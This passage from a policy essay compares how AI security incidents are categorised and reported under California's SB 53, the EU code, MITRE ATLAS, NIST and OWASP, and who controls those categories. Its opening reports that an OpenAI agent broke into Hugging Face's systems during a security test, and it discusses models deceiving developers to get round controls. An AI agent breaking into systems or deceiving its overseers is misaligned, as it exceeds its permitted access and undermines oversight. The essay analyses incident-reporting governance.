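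The same problem arises when no attacker is involved, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. SB 53 covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on what OpenAI was testing for and whether the agent used deception. The break-in fits better as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's voluntary code for providers of the most capable models, which OpenAI signed. The code calls for a first report of such a breach within five days.

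A regulator could fix this without adopting all of ATLAS by adding two fields from the common core to its form, one for the kind of event and one for the broad method. It could keep its own threshold for who has to report. California has a reason to consider this soon, because from January 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents reported to it.

### Who can change a category?

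A dispute over how to categorize one security issue helped attackers for seven months. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. In 2023 researchers pointed out that anyone who could reach a certain part of it could run programs there without permission. Colter and colleagues explain that people disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or an intended feature, so security scans didn't look for it. Attackers used this access to steal data and computing time, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

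MITRE, NIST and OWASP each have the last word on their own categories.

| | MITRE (ATT&CK and ATLAS) | NIST taxonomy | OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | MITRE's staff | The authors and the agency | Project leaders and volunteers, with votes on some entries |
| Who pays | Mainly the US government, with member companies funding some projects | Congress | Sponsors, members and volunteers' time |
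| How outsiders contribute | Proposals, shared incidents and joint projects | Comments on drafts | Joining the project |
| How a category ends | MITRE marks it as withdrawn or points to its replacement | A new edition replaces the old one | The next list leaves it out |
| Typical wait for a new version | One month for ATLAS, about six for ATT&CK | One to two years | More than a year |

Companies can influence ATLAS most directly through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where paying members work on projects with MITRE's staff. Colter and colleagues name 15 partners in the 2024 project, including banks, security companies and Microsoft. The bank Standard Chartered helped describe how attackers could change the behaviour of a model whose weights they can edit. Intel argued for better logs of who uses a model. MITRE therefore hears from companies that run AI systems as well as those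 that study them.

Such companies can also steer the catalogue towards problems they know about or sell products for. Zenity, which helped MITRE write techniques for attacks on agents, sells software that protects agents. Its techniques may be excellent, and few others knew the subject as well. But a hospital or a charity with a different problem is less likely to have staff who can spend weeks on a proposal. MITRE could show whether this matters by publishing the proposals it rejects and its reasons for rejecting them.

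All three organisations had to deal with attacks on agents, but they did so at different speeds. MITRE added the techniques it developed with Zenity in autumn 2025. OWASP published its list for agents that December. NIST released a draft index of such attacks in November 2026, about a year after MITRE, and is still taking comments. NIST's version may prove more careful, but for a year a security team that used only NIST's taxonomy had little guidance on these attacks.

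However, a monthly release doesn't guarantee a quick decision. Version 20 of ATT&CK came out four months after Anthropic proposed categories for autonomous attacks, and it still had no technique for an agent that links the stages of an attack. Even a large AI company can't add a category to ATT&CK on its own. This is a reassuring sign of MITRE's independence from vendors, but it is frustrating for anyone who needs the category now.

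### One organisation, a consortium or the government?

A single organisation such as MITRE can decide quickly and keep its categories consistent, because a small team applies the same rules to every proposal. But it is vulnerable to losing its funding. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run CVE was about to expire. For a day nobody could be sure who would assign CVE numbers to new flaws, until CISA extended the contract at the last minute.

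A consortium spreads the cost, so losing one sponsor would do less damage. It can also stop one company from favouring its own products, as SAFE's draft principles are meant to do. But members have to negotiate, and they may share interests that outsiders don't. AI developers, for example, might all prefer a narrow definition of an incident. Giving seats to victims, researchers and insurers would help, provided they can vote as well as comment.

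Unlike the other two, governments can require reports. They can also pay for work that benefits everyone. But politics can affect their categories. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in its draft taxonomy after a presidential order, although the attacks had not changed. Government control may also discourage foreign companies from reporting, and a US agency's priorities can change whenever its leadership does.

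| | Independence | Speed | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single organisation | Depends on who funds it | Fast when its staff agree | At risk if the main funder leaves |
| Consortium | Good if no group of members dominates | Slower, because members negotiate | Can survive the loss of one sponsor |
| Government | Weak against political orders | Usually slow, except when leaders intervene | Secure in law, less so in staff and budget |

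These jobs can be split between organisations. A consortium looks like the best choice to control the small core of categories that every report would use. The core would change rarely, so slow negotiation would do little harm, and regulators in several countries would find it easier to adopt categories that no single government or vendor controls. MITRE could keep updating its detailed techniques every month.

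The collection of reports needs more protection than the categories do. Anyone can copy a published taxonomy and continue it under another name, since NIST's text is free of copyright in the United States and OWASP and MITRE license theirs for reuse. If an exchange closes, nobody can continue it the same way, because its confidential reports may have to stay sealed or be destroyed, and its replacement would have to earn each company's trust from scratch. An exchange should therefore decide in advance who would inherit its records, and ask contributors to agree to that when they join.
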